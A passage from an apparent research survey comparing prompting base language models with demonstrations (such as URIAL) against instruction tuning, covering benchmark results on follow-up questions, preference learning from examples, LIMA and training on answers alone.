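On the first turn, URIAL beat tuning only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their tests of URIAL. On the second turn, it did worse than tuning with every model. The gap was also wider for later models. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score of Meta's tuned version rose by 1.59 points, while that of the base model prompted with URIAL rose by only 0.10.

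GPT-4-Base's score fell by almost three points between the first and second turns, while the tuned GPT-4 held steady. The drop probably came from trouble keeping up the role of assistant, not from a lack of knowledge. Averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base came closest to the tuned model in mathematics, at 5.98 to 6.80, and was furthest behind in the humanities, at 5.93 to 9.95. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 9.00 in the humanities with the same prompt. These comparisons rest on only ten conversations per subject.

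Huang and colleagues also found that URIAL struggled with follow-ups, but their scores were much lower. They gave Llama-2-70B with URIAL 6.34 and 4.34 for the two turns, where the table above has 7.61 and 6.61, figures which the researchers took from the URIAL project's own records. The set-ups differed in several ways:

- Huang and colleagues compressed the 70B model.
- Their version of URIAL contained the refusal to help with torture. The version printed in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* has a worked arithmetic problem instead, and its system prompt mentions mathematics, coding and role-play, which are all MT-Bench subjects.
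- The URIAL project's settings penalise repetition in base models, while Huang and colleagues report only that they picked the most likely token each time.
- Huang and colleagues do not name the judge for this test. The other scores come from GPT-4.

The prompt cannot explain the whole difference, because the 70B chat model, which used no demonstrations, also scored lower in Huang and colleagues' results, averaging 6.31 against 7.20. That gap is about half the size of the one for URIAL. Still, in both sets of results, the prompted base model lost about three times as many points between the first and second turns as the chat model did.

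### Demonstrations with a second turn

If base models fail at follow-up questions because no demonstration contains one, adding follow-ups to the demonstrations should help. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
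| URIAL with a second turn added | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn examples, with labels | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Tuned version, no demonstrations | 7.21 | 7.73 |

Adding a second turn to each of the three URIAL demonstrations closed nearly half the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and the tuned model. Mistral gained little until the prompt also included three more conversations and labels separating the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones. Adding six conversations worked no better than adding three.

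The labels may have helped because each query in the URIAL prompt is unrelated to the one before it, so a model that continues the pattern should treat a user's follow-up as a fresh question too. Labeling some of the examples as longer conversations would make this less likely. The same pattern would also explain why Mistral did slightly worse on follow-ups with URIAL than with no demonstrations.

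### More demonstrations

The same researchers added up to about 50 demonstrations to Mistral-7B-v0.2's prompt and up to 250 to Llama-3.1-8B's. They drew them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote to exercise random pairs of skills, such as designing a training course and using digital tools. First-turn scores rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 3 to 20, and levelled off by about 30. Llama's first-turn scores declined slightly beyond 100 demonstrations. Second-turn scores fell as the researchers added more single-turn demonstrations, eventually below those of the bare base model.

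On AlpacaEval 2.0, one SkillMix demonstration raised Mistral's win rate from 2.92% to 11.98%. The win rate was 14.86% with ten demonstrations and 13.80% with fifty. Llama's was 15.11% with ten and 15.49% with fifty.

Choosing the examples well helped as much as adding many. The researchers tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three, kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score, and then searched for a fifth and a sixth.

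| Demonstrations | Mistral, MT-Bench first turn | Llama, MT-Bench first turn | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 6.95 | 8.22% | 7.28% |
| URIAL and one chosen example | 7.52 | 7.61 | 7.53% | 8.61% |
| URIAL and three chosen examples | 7.43 | 7.81 | 8.55% | 8.19% |

A single example chosen by search matched the best MT-Bench score from random examples. But the search used MT-Bench's own questions to pick examples, and the gains on AlpacaEval were small and uneven, so part of the improvement was specific to MT-Bench.

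Both readings are consistent with gains that stop early, so the evidence that separates them is where the gains stop and which demands they cover. Llama's best first-turn score is 7.81, below the tuned version's 8.27. Under the elicitation reading, this gap must come from something that tuning adds beyond the ability to follow instructions, such as preferences learned through RLHF. Answers to follow-up questions improved with two-turn demonstrations but got worse with extra single-turn ones, as the imitation reading predicts.

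Later studies of other tasks also found that adding demonstrations to a prompt eventually stops helping. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All four improved with the first demonstrations, then got worse as more were added. In a related test, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, though less for a 14B model than for a 7B one. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that hundreds of demonstrations worked no better than a handful on mathematics problems, and led to more formatting errors in the output. The paper attributes this to the model having learned to solve such problems in pre-training, so that extra examples add little. It suggests that long prompts are more useful for adapting a model to a specific task it hasn't already learned.

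### The same examples as a prompt and as training data

Developers tune official chat models on far more data than a prompt can hold, which puts prompting at a disadvantage in comparisons with those models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* therefore also compares prompting and tuning on equal numbers of SkillMix examples, from 3 up to the most that would fit in the prompt. For tuning alone, it goes up to 4,000 examples.

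On the first turn, Mistral scored almost the same with prompting and tuning up to 50 examples, and tuning improved further after that. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead from 3 to 30 examples. Tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* reports a similar trade-off. Three demonstrations worked as well as tuning on 5,000 examples, but with more data, tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. A few good examples in the prompt are thus an efficient way to get a decent single answer.

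Tuning Mistral on more SkillMix examples kept improving its answers to follow-up questions, almost to the level of the official tuned model, even though every example has only one turn and so contains no follow-up question. Putting more of the same examples in the prompt made those answers worse.

Huang and colleagues' tuned models don't fit this pattern so well. Their 70B model trained on Alpaca scored 6.64 on the first turn and 3.03 on the second, a bigger fall than URIAL's. They had cut off its training texts at 512 tokens, shorter than many two-turn conversations, which may have contributed to the fall. Tuning can evidently produce a model that handles follow-ups without having seen any in training, but it doesn't always.

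The two methods may differ because URIAL mainly helps the model start an answer. On 25 SkillMix answers, the researchers measured how far each method shifted Mistral's next-token predictions from those of the bare base model. URIAL shifted them noticeably only for the first few tokens, and the difference then fell to almost zero. Tuning on as few as three examples shifted them throughout the answer. All the models were given the same prepared text, so the measurement has the same weakness as every comparison on a shared answer.

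### Newer base models

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, repeated Lin and colleagues' 1,000-item test on models from 2024, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The averages below are out of 5 and leave out safety.

| Model | Template only | URIAL | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
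| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL nearly matched tuning for EuroLLM 9B but fell far short for both Llama models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest this is because Meta also trained its chat models on people's preferences, whereas EuroLLM's developers did not. A small gap between prompting and tuning may therefore be due as much to modest tuning as to a capable base model.

They also translated the test and the demonstrations into French and Spanish and rated whether answers were in the right language. The base models averaged 4.39 with only a template, 4.87 with URIAL and 4.94 after tuning. Here the demonstrations did show which language to use, and with them the base models used it almost as reliably as the tuned ones.

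Tests on base models from 2025 and 2026 often reveal less about the models' abilities than they seem to, because the models get no prompt that they can use. In *ContractBench* (2026), every task requires tool calls, and all ten base models scored 0%, including Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral-3. The paper presents the contrast with tuned versions as its cleanest evidence that the required behaviour comes from training after pre-training. But it also explains that base models lack a format for tool calls, so they wrote ordinary text, all of which the checking program rejected. The zero scores at every size therefore show that the format was missing, but they don't measure what these models could do if the prompt demonstrated it. Llama-2-70B, for example, did better than its chat version on T-Eval once it had a suitable prompt.

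A chat format can't reliably replace demonstrations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format, so the researchers had to put "Answer the following question" before each question instead. Llama-2-7B had replied sensibly when prompted in ChatML. Llama-2 probably processed the ChatML markers as ordinary characters, while Qwen's vocabulary has special tokens for them that the base model had not learned to use.

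*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) doesn't score base models on IFEval before training because they have no chat template, although Huang and colleagues had scored Llama-2 without one. It does report their scores after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for meeting checkable constraints. The Llama-3.1-8B base model reached 88.2 on IFEval, compared with 92.2 for an instruction-tuned version given the same training, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8, compared with 89.1. Instruction tuning beforehand made little difference. Base models can therefore learn to follow such constraints, but without scores from before the training, we can't tell how much of the skill they already had.

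### Missed demands and overriding patterns

When a prompted base model exceeds a word limit, it may not have recognized the limit as a requirement, or it may have recognized it but the demonstrations made a different kind of answer more probable. The second explanation fits the elicitation reading, because the model would already have the ability and a better prompt would bring it out.

Demonstrations can override an ability that a model already has. The tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 7.18 on follow-up questions without a prompt, but 6.48 with URIAL, which uses three single-turn examples. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a related effect, in which models given one or three examples answered in the right format and then generated new questions, as if to continue the series.

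Researchers have also tested models on prompts where an instruction conflicts with a pattern. In a task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the prompt contained a repetitive pattern and an instruction to break it. All the models did badly, and in most model families only the smallest got any items right, possibly because they were worse at noticing the pattern. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 earlier replies that did something else. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, the models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and general ability predicted these rates poorly. A model that scores well on other tests may still follow the pattern, so disobeying the instruction in such a prompt is poor evidence that the model didn't understand it.

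But overriding doesn't explain the whole gap. The bare 70B Llama-2 had no demonstrations in its prompt and still scored only 30.9 on IFEval, against the chat model's 45.5. On follow-up questions, removing URIAL from Mistral-7B-v0.2's prompt closed only 0.13 points of its 1.66-point gap with the tuned version. The elicitation reading could still be right, because a bare prompt doesn't show that an answer should follow. Two-turn demonstrations avoid both problems, and they closed well over half of Llama-3.1-8B's gap on follow-ups. The remaining point or so could come from a missing ability or a still imperfect prompt.

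The equivalent test for constraints would use a prompt whose demonstrations each obey a checkable constraint, then test the model on other kinds of constraints. If a base model then did as well as a tuned one, that would show that URIAL's style caused the low scores. Huang and colleagues used URIAL's three questions throughout and acknowledge that they did not try other kinds.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) comes closest to ruling out both explanations, though it uses labelled tasks rather than open requests. It gives base models four solved examples of the task they are about to do, in the same wording as the question, so the examples neither obscure what is being asked nor conflict with it. The tuned models had no training on any of the eleven test tasks. Even so, every base model scored lower on every measure when prompted with examples than when tuned with the best method.

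## Whether demonstrations can convey particular people's preferences

Most tests so far measure whether a base model can answer in a way that nearly everyone likes, and URIAL's assistant manner is the same for every user. But people often disagree about which answer is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that annotators comparing two answers may agree only about 65% of the time. One reason is that requests leave out relevant details. For instance, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

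A model can't learn from pre-training what a particular user likes, so that information has to come from the prompt. Given demonstrations, the model might infer the user's preference and apply it to other requests, or it might only copy surface habits, such as a sign-off or a typical length. The two can look the same on requests similar to the demonstrations.

### One preference, given three ways

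Suppose someone likes messages that open with the request and skip the pleasantries. Before asking a model for a note to a neighbour about a barking dog, they could put any of these in the prompt:

| Form | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Example answer | A message they once sent their landlord: "Please fix the heating by Friday. It has been off since Monday." |
| Preferred and rejected answers | The same message, marked as preferred, and another marked as rejected: "I hope you're having a lovely week! I just wanted to mention that the heating seems to be off. Could someone look at it by Friday?" |
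| Principle | "Open with the request and leave out pleasantries." |

The example answer is ambiguous. A model might conclude that this person likes short messages, blunt ones, or deadlines, and in the last case it might write to the neighbour asking for the dog to be quiet by Friday. Adding the rejected answer helps. Both messages mention Friday and only one has pleasantries, which suggests that the preference is about bluntness rather than deadlines. But the messages also differ in length, so the person may simply prefer short ones. The written principle is clearer than either kind of example, provided that the model follows written instructions and the person can put the preference into words.

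*POPI* (2025) and *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) both use a language model to summarise a person's preferred and rejected answers, then put the summary in the prompt.

### Demonstrations that people wrote themselves

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on real people. Sixteen participants, many of them doctoral students used to prompting, each named four emails they might need to write, such as a request for feedback from an adviser. Each participant wrote two versions of two of these emails, giving four demonstrations per person. Five methods then generated the other two emails, and each participant made 20 blind comparisons between the results, 320 in all.

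| Method | Model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | GPT-4 | 27.3% |
| Prompt that the participant wrote and revised | GPT-4 | 46.9% |
| Four demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-4 | 51.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.5% |
| DITTO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 68.8% |

DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues' training method, repeatedly has the model write emails and trains it to prefer the participant's version to its own.

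The demonstrations nearly doubled GPT-4's share of wins on emails that were not among them, so they conveyed something that also applied to new emails. They also did at least as well as the participants' own written instructions. Each method took part in 128 comparisons, and the demonstrations won only about six more than the written instructions and five fewer than ordinary fine-tuning, differences too small to rank the three methods. DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

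It is less clear that the models learned what set one participant apart from another. The phrases that distinguished GPT-4's emails from DITTO's were largely clichés, such as "hope this message finds you well", so participants may have preferred almost any email that sounded less like GPT-4. Showing each participant emails based on someone else's demonstrations would test this, but that was not among the study's five methods.

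The base version of Mistral was much worse than DITTO at imitating particular authors, even though a base model has no assistant habits to overcome. Shaikh and colleagues compared the two on a separate benchmark of emails and blog posts, with GPT-4 judging which text sounded more like a given author. The base model with demonstrations won only 9.4% of comparisons against DITTO, and fine-tuning it on the same texts raised this only to 10.4%. The researchers suspect that a handful of examples is too few to teach both instruction following and a personal style. If so, adding a few general demonstrations of instruction following to the author's texts might help.

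### Preferred and rejected answers with base models

Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO*, worked with three base models of 2023 and a dataset in which people had marked one answer as better than another. The model writes several candidate answers with preferred answers as demonstrations, and the method then uses the same model to choose among them. If $x$ is the question, $y$ a candidate, and $d^+$ and $d^-$ are sets of preferred and rejected demonstrations, the score is

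$$\hat{S} = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid d^+, x)}{\pi(y \mid d^-, x)}.$$

The method selects the candidate whose probability rises most when the prompt contains good examples instead of bad ones. A simpler score, $S$, uses the model's probability with no demonstrations as the baseline, instead of its probability with bad ones. The table gives average scores from a reward model. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the demonstrations, and its own answers scored 83.6.

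| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | −30.7 | −11.8 |
| Demonstrations | 57.0 | 63.7 |
| Demonstrations, choice by $S$ | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Demonstrations, choice by $\hat{S}$ | 63.7 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuning on Llama-2-chat's answers | 57.6 | 63.4 |

Comparing with rejected answers worked better than comparing with no demonstrations in all nine combinations of model and data source, by 1.4 to 7.8 points. The base models therefore got some information from the contrast between good and bad answers.

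Most of the improvement, though, came from who wrote the demonstrations. With demonstrations from the original dataset, Llama-2-7B with $\hat{S}$ scored only −10.5, close to the −11.7 average of the dataset's own answers. Song and colleagues also suggest that harmlessness may need only a change of style, while helpfulness needs more substance. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B with demonstrations alone closed about 91% of its gap to the chat model on harmlessness, but 65% on helpfulness.

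This test measured general preferences, scored by a reward model, so it provides little evidence about individuals. It does help show whether the preference comes from the weights or the prompt. Demonstrations can also steer a base model towards answers that most people would reject, and Song and colleagues did this on purpose to obtain the bottom line of $\hat{S}$. Since the same weights can produce both kinds of answer, a base model may be able to tell good answers from bad ones without being inclined to give the good ones. The ability is in the weights, and the prompt largely determines how the model uses it.

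### Examples of human judgments

A person's ratings of other texts also provide information about their preferences. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had three tuned models rate texts on 29 tasks, such as judging how fluent a summary was or how risky a medical question was. They then added one example for each possible rating, using only examples on which human raters had agreed.

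On average this hardly changed how often the models matched people's ratings. Agreement rose by 0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B. The averages conceal some very large changes in both directions:

| Model and task | No examples | One example per rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, fluency of summaries | 4.5% | 35.57% |
| Llama 3 70B, fluency of summaries | 2.58% | 4.55% |
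| Mixtral 8x7B, coherence of reasoning (e-SNLI) | 39.39% | 86.32% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, consistency of summaries | 68.84% | 12.00% |

A simple correction did far better than the examples. The researchers used up to 100 human ratings to find which human label usually went with each of the model's labels, then relabelled the model's output accordingly. On one medical task, models had called many questions "non-serious" where a nurse chose "not medical", and relabelling raised agreement from 5–11% to 68–80%.

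This doesn't necessarily mean the corrected models judged more like people. On fluency, the three very different models ended up at 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2%. The similarity suggests that the correction often gave the most common human rating, whatever the text. A model can therefore agree closely with a person's ratings by giving the number that person usually picks.

Part of this should carry over to base models, because one example per rating gives any model little information about where someone draws the line between a 3 and a 4. The examples could still affect base models differently, since van den Burg and colleagues attribute the models' overly positive ratings partly to fine-tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and finds that instruction tuning generally makes models worse at adapting to examples in the prompt. However, tuning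 helped in seven comparisons, two of which involved predicting which chatbot answers an individual would prefer. Base models may thus have an advantage on many kinds of judgment, but not on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which matters most for an assistant.

### Working out a preference and applying it

A model can get a person's preference wrong in two ways. It can misread the preference, or read it correctly and misapply it. Pitis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one answer is than another for someone with preference $c$, let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the model's estimate of that difference, and let $\hat{c}$ be the model's guess at the preference. Then

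$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model knew the true preference, and the second is the error from guessing it wrong.

To measure both, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo invent five user profiles and choose between pairs of answers as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then had to reconstruct each profile from a few of those choices. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained for this used each reconstructed profile to predict that user's choices on other prompts.

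| Information about the user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

After 32 choices, using the guessed profile instead of the true one lowered accuracy by only about four points, so most of the remaining error came from applying the profile or from inconsistent choices by GPT-4 Turbo. Base models were much worse at applying a profile. Given the true profiles, the 70B Llama 3 base model predicted 63.2% of choices correctly, compared with 79.6% for the tuned version.

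In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) inferred preferences from corrections. GPT-4 wrote 200 summaries or emails, and a second GPT-4, playing the user, edited them to suit hidden preferences. The preferences depended on the source of the text. For example, summaries of encyclopedia articles had to use bullet points, and summaries of news had to read like a story for young children. The table shows the total editing in tokens, where less is better.

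| Information given to the writer | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Five past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Five past edits, with a request to infer the preference first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| Written preferences inferred after earlier edits | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Past edits helped GPT-4 with summaries but not with emails, whereas the written preferences cut the editing of emails by about two thirds. The edits evidently contained enough information to write much better emails, but GPT-4 didn't use it well when it saw the edits only as examples. For a tuned model, at least, describing a preference can work much better than demonstrating it.

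Real people played a small part in this study. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority favoured the version based on written preferences over the one based on raw edits in 73.3% of cases. Three other people edited some summaries, but to fit a preference that the researchers assigned. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a simple style or format preference, but does not show whether it can recover the vaguer and less consistent preferences that people have. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses both human and simulated users, and compares prompts containing only a person's demographic details, such as age and gender, with prompts that also summarise their past preferences.

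### Knowing when a preference applies

Someone who likes blunt emails may still want a gentle letter of condolence. A model that has learned this person's preference, rather than a habit of writing bluntly, should make such exceptions. It should also apply the preference to new kinds of tasks where it is relevant, for instance by leaving pleasantries out of a report.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a simulated user wanted different summary styles for texts from different sources. When GPT-4 inferred a single preference from all past edits and used it for every text, its summaries needed more editing (57,915 tokens) than when it had no information about the user's preferences (48,269 tokens). A better method, which looked up preferences from similar texts, still seems to have mixed some of them up. The user wanted film reviews summarized as direct, concise questions and answers, but near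 the end of the experiment GPT-4's description of this preference included "Whimsical Clarity". GPT-4 had also used "whimsical" to describe the preference for summaries of scientific papers, which the user wanted written like tweets, with emojis.

Two benchmarks test this selectivity directly. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a model receives several preferences, stated outright or implied by earlier conversation, and has to decide whether to apply or suppress each one. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model chooses correctly between ignoring a remembered preference, taking it into account and letting it dominate the answer. A model that copied a habit from the prompt would tend to apply it everywhere and fail the items where it doesn't belong.

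*PACIFIC* (2026) reports that a person's past preferences can substantially improve a model's predictions on a new question when they reflect the same personality trait as the question. The benefit is uneven, since accuracy with five such preferences in the prompt ranged from 42.5% to 95% across the paper's conditions.

### Preferences that conflict with the usual answer

A preference is easiest to distinguish from a general liking for good answers when the two conflict. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which every pair of answers has two opposing criteria. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts and the other is discussion of the effect on the food industry, and a different answer is better under each. A model that ignores the criterion will be right about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and human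 checkers agreed with 97% of a sample of 100.

Another test used ordinary pairs of answers from a different benchmark and added an instruction to rate poor answers higher because "we are seeking bad examples". A model that follows the instruction should mostly choose the answer that is normally worse.

| Llama 3 version | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice under opposing criteria | 67.9% | 85.0% | 72.6% | 92.5% |
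| Normally better answer chosen, no instruction | 83.1% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| Normally better answer chosen, bad examples wanted | 77.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% | 30.8% |

The base models did clearly better than chance when a stated criterion decided the answer, so they could use it to some extent. This favours the elicitation reading, though the tuned models did much better. But the request for bad examples reversed most of the tuned 70B model's choices and had no effect on the base version's. Tuning did not guarantee this reversal, as the request had almost no effect on the tuned 8B model. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that tuned models often follow a stated principle only in part. In its example, a model told to act as a charismatic poet gives a plain, direct answer.

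The 70B base model may not have treated the request as an instruction, or it may have done so and still leaned towards its usual ratings. Demonstrations in the prompt that rate bad answers highly would help to separate these explanations. Song and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect an effect, because their base models responded to examples of rejected answers. Those models were smaller and wrote answers instead of rating them, but the contrast with the 70B model suggests that a base model may pick up an unusual preference more readily from examples than from a statement of it.

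## How little training produces the same behaviour

When a prompt contains demonstrations, the model can copy from them as it writes its answer. To avoid this problem, researchers train a base model on a small set of examples, then ask it questions with no examples in the prompt. If it now follows many kinds of instruction that the training never covered, the training can hardly have taught it each one. The base model probably had the ability already, or nearly had it. The argument is strongest when the training examples contain no instructions at all.

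This argument is still indirect, because training changes the weights. It can show that a base model is close to following instructions, but not that a prompt is enough to make it follow them. It also assumes that the base model had not already learned from instructions and answers during pre-training, which is false for many recent base models.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter Llama-1 model on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens, and called the result LIMA. They used no reinforcement learning. Some examples came from websites, and the researchers wrote 200 answers themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. They included thirteen harmful or toxic prompts with answers that refused at least part of the request.

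Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other systems from April 2023. They found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and text-davinci-003's 65%, counting ties in LIMA's favour. These four systems had different base models from LIMA's, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning. Zhou and colleagues made the fifth system by tuning LIMA's own base model on the 52,000 examples of the original Alpaca set, so that comparison does isolate it, and people tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

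The researchers also read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training data contained an example in a related format, such as advice or a letter, so the researchers added 13 prompts with no such example. LIMA met the request in 16 of the 20 prompts that had no related example. When asked to order a pizza, it explained how to order one online and said it could not place the order without the user's card details. These results support the elicitation reading, though the sample is small and the researchers graded the answers themselves.

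Refusals carried over less well. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA recommended a medicine and gave guidelines for using it.

People liked LIMA's answers, but this is also weak evidence that it can follow exact constraints, since Llama-2 models trained on the same examples scored about as low on IFEval as base models prompted with URIAL. Zhou and colleagues found that using 16 times as much training data did not improve a 7B model's ratings, but other researchers dispute that the gains from tuning level off so early.

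### Thirty conversations

Each of LIMA's training examples had a single turn. In ten live conversations, it often referred back to earlier messages correctly, but in six it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges. One user asked what it would do with a time machine, then asked it to turn the answer into a fictional essay, but LIMA mostly repeated its answer.

Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the 1,000 examples and trained a new version from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. When asked for the fictional essay, the new version wrote a story in which the traveller meets the Egyptian adviser Imhotep, but it then suggested a title about ancient astronauts, who do not appear in the story.

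Zhou and colleagues infer that the model learned to continue conversations in pre-training, because thirty conversations cannot show it how to continue every discussion. Two-turn demonstrations had a similar effect, closing much of Llama-3.1-8B's gap on follow-up questions. But Zhou and colleagues' first thousand examples had not fully brought out the ability. They also report that as few as six examples could determine whether a model could write text with a complex structure. A base model may have an ability and still need examples of that ability before it uses it reliably.

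### Training on answers alone

LIMA's examples still show how an answer relates to a request. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed that information. They trained base models on LIMA's answers and left the space for the instruction empty. For answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$, this training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(r_i \mid \text{empty instruction}).$$

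A model judge then compared each model's responses on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, against those of the same base model trained on LIMA's instructions and answers together. A win rate of 50% would mean the two did equally well. Llama-2-7B trained on answers alone had a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the untrained base model. For OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an AI2 model, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

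Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the training text could have revealed the link between instructions and answers. The text labelled the user's and the assistant's turns, but replacing these labels with meaningless ones led to the same conclusions. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers also begin by restating the question. After they roughly filtered out these openings, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

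To explain the result, they tested whether base models already match answers to instructions. Given an instruction $q$, its own answer $r$ and a good answer $r'$ to some other instruction, they checked how often

$$p_\theta(r \mid q) > p_\theta(r' \mid q).$$

The Llama-2 base model preferred the fitting answer in 80.4% of pairs, and the tuned one did in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model thus prefers the fitting answer about as often as a tuned model does, but it may give both answers a lower probability than other text, such as a list of further questions. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the model then produces one that fits because it already preferred fitting answers.

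The same explanation would account for the finding in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that answers without questions worked almost as well in a prompt as complete pairs. But the matching test is easy because a model only needs to stay on topic, for example by giving a tiramisu recipe a higher probability than a cover letter after a question about tiramisu. A better test of whether base models understand instructions would compare two answers on the same topic, only one of which follows the instruction.

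### Training on one narrow task

LIMA's answers also show what a good answer looks like in general. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on data such as poems or chess games, which are poor examples of how to answer most requests. The table gives these models' win rates against the same LIMA-trained models.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
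| Short requests with Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems with solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Titles with poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Names of dishes with recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Players' ratings with chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| LIMA's answers without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Only the chess models answered almost everything in the format of their training data, producing chess games. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves. The models trained on poetry or code did not answer every question in verse or code. The mathematics model used its trained notation on questions that resembled school mathematics and wrote fairly ordinary prose for other questions, though it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did.

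These results are hard to explain as imitation, because neither the prompt nor the training data contained suitable answers for the models to imitate. However, the models' answers were often poor. When asked how the US states got their names, the mathematics model addressed the question but listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes, while saying it was named "after the King of Georgia".

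### Three handwritten rules

Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions without training it. At each step they multiplied the base model's probability for every candidate token $w$ by a second probability, which came from three rules they had written by hand:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule makes the answer steadily more likely to end as it gets longer. Another changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For instance, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because base models used such words to refuse harmless requests. The remaining rule is a repetition penalty, much like the one in URIAL's settings.

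The rules raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, about as high as with the best narrow training set. Leaving out the rule about endings lowered it to 10.4%, leaving out the repetition rule to 14.3%, and leaving out the word changes to 16.3%. Because none of the rules depends on what the user asked, whatever makes the answer fit the question must come from the base model. This is strong evidence for the elicitation reading.

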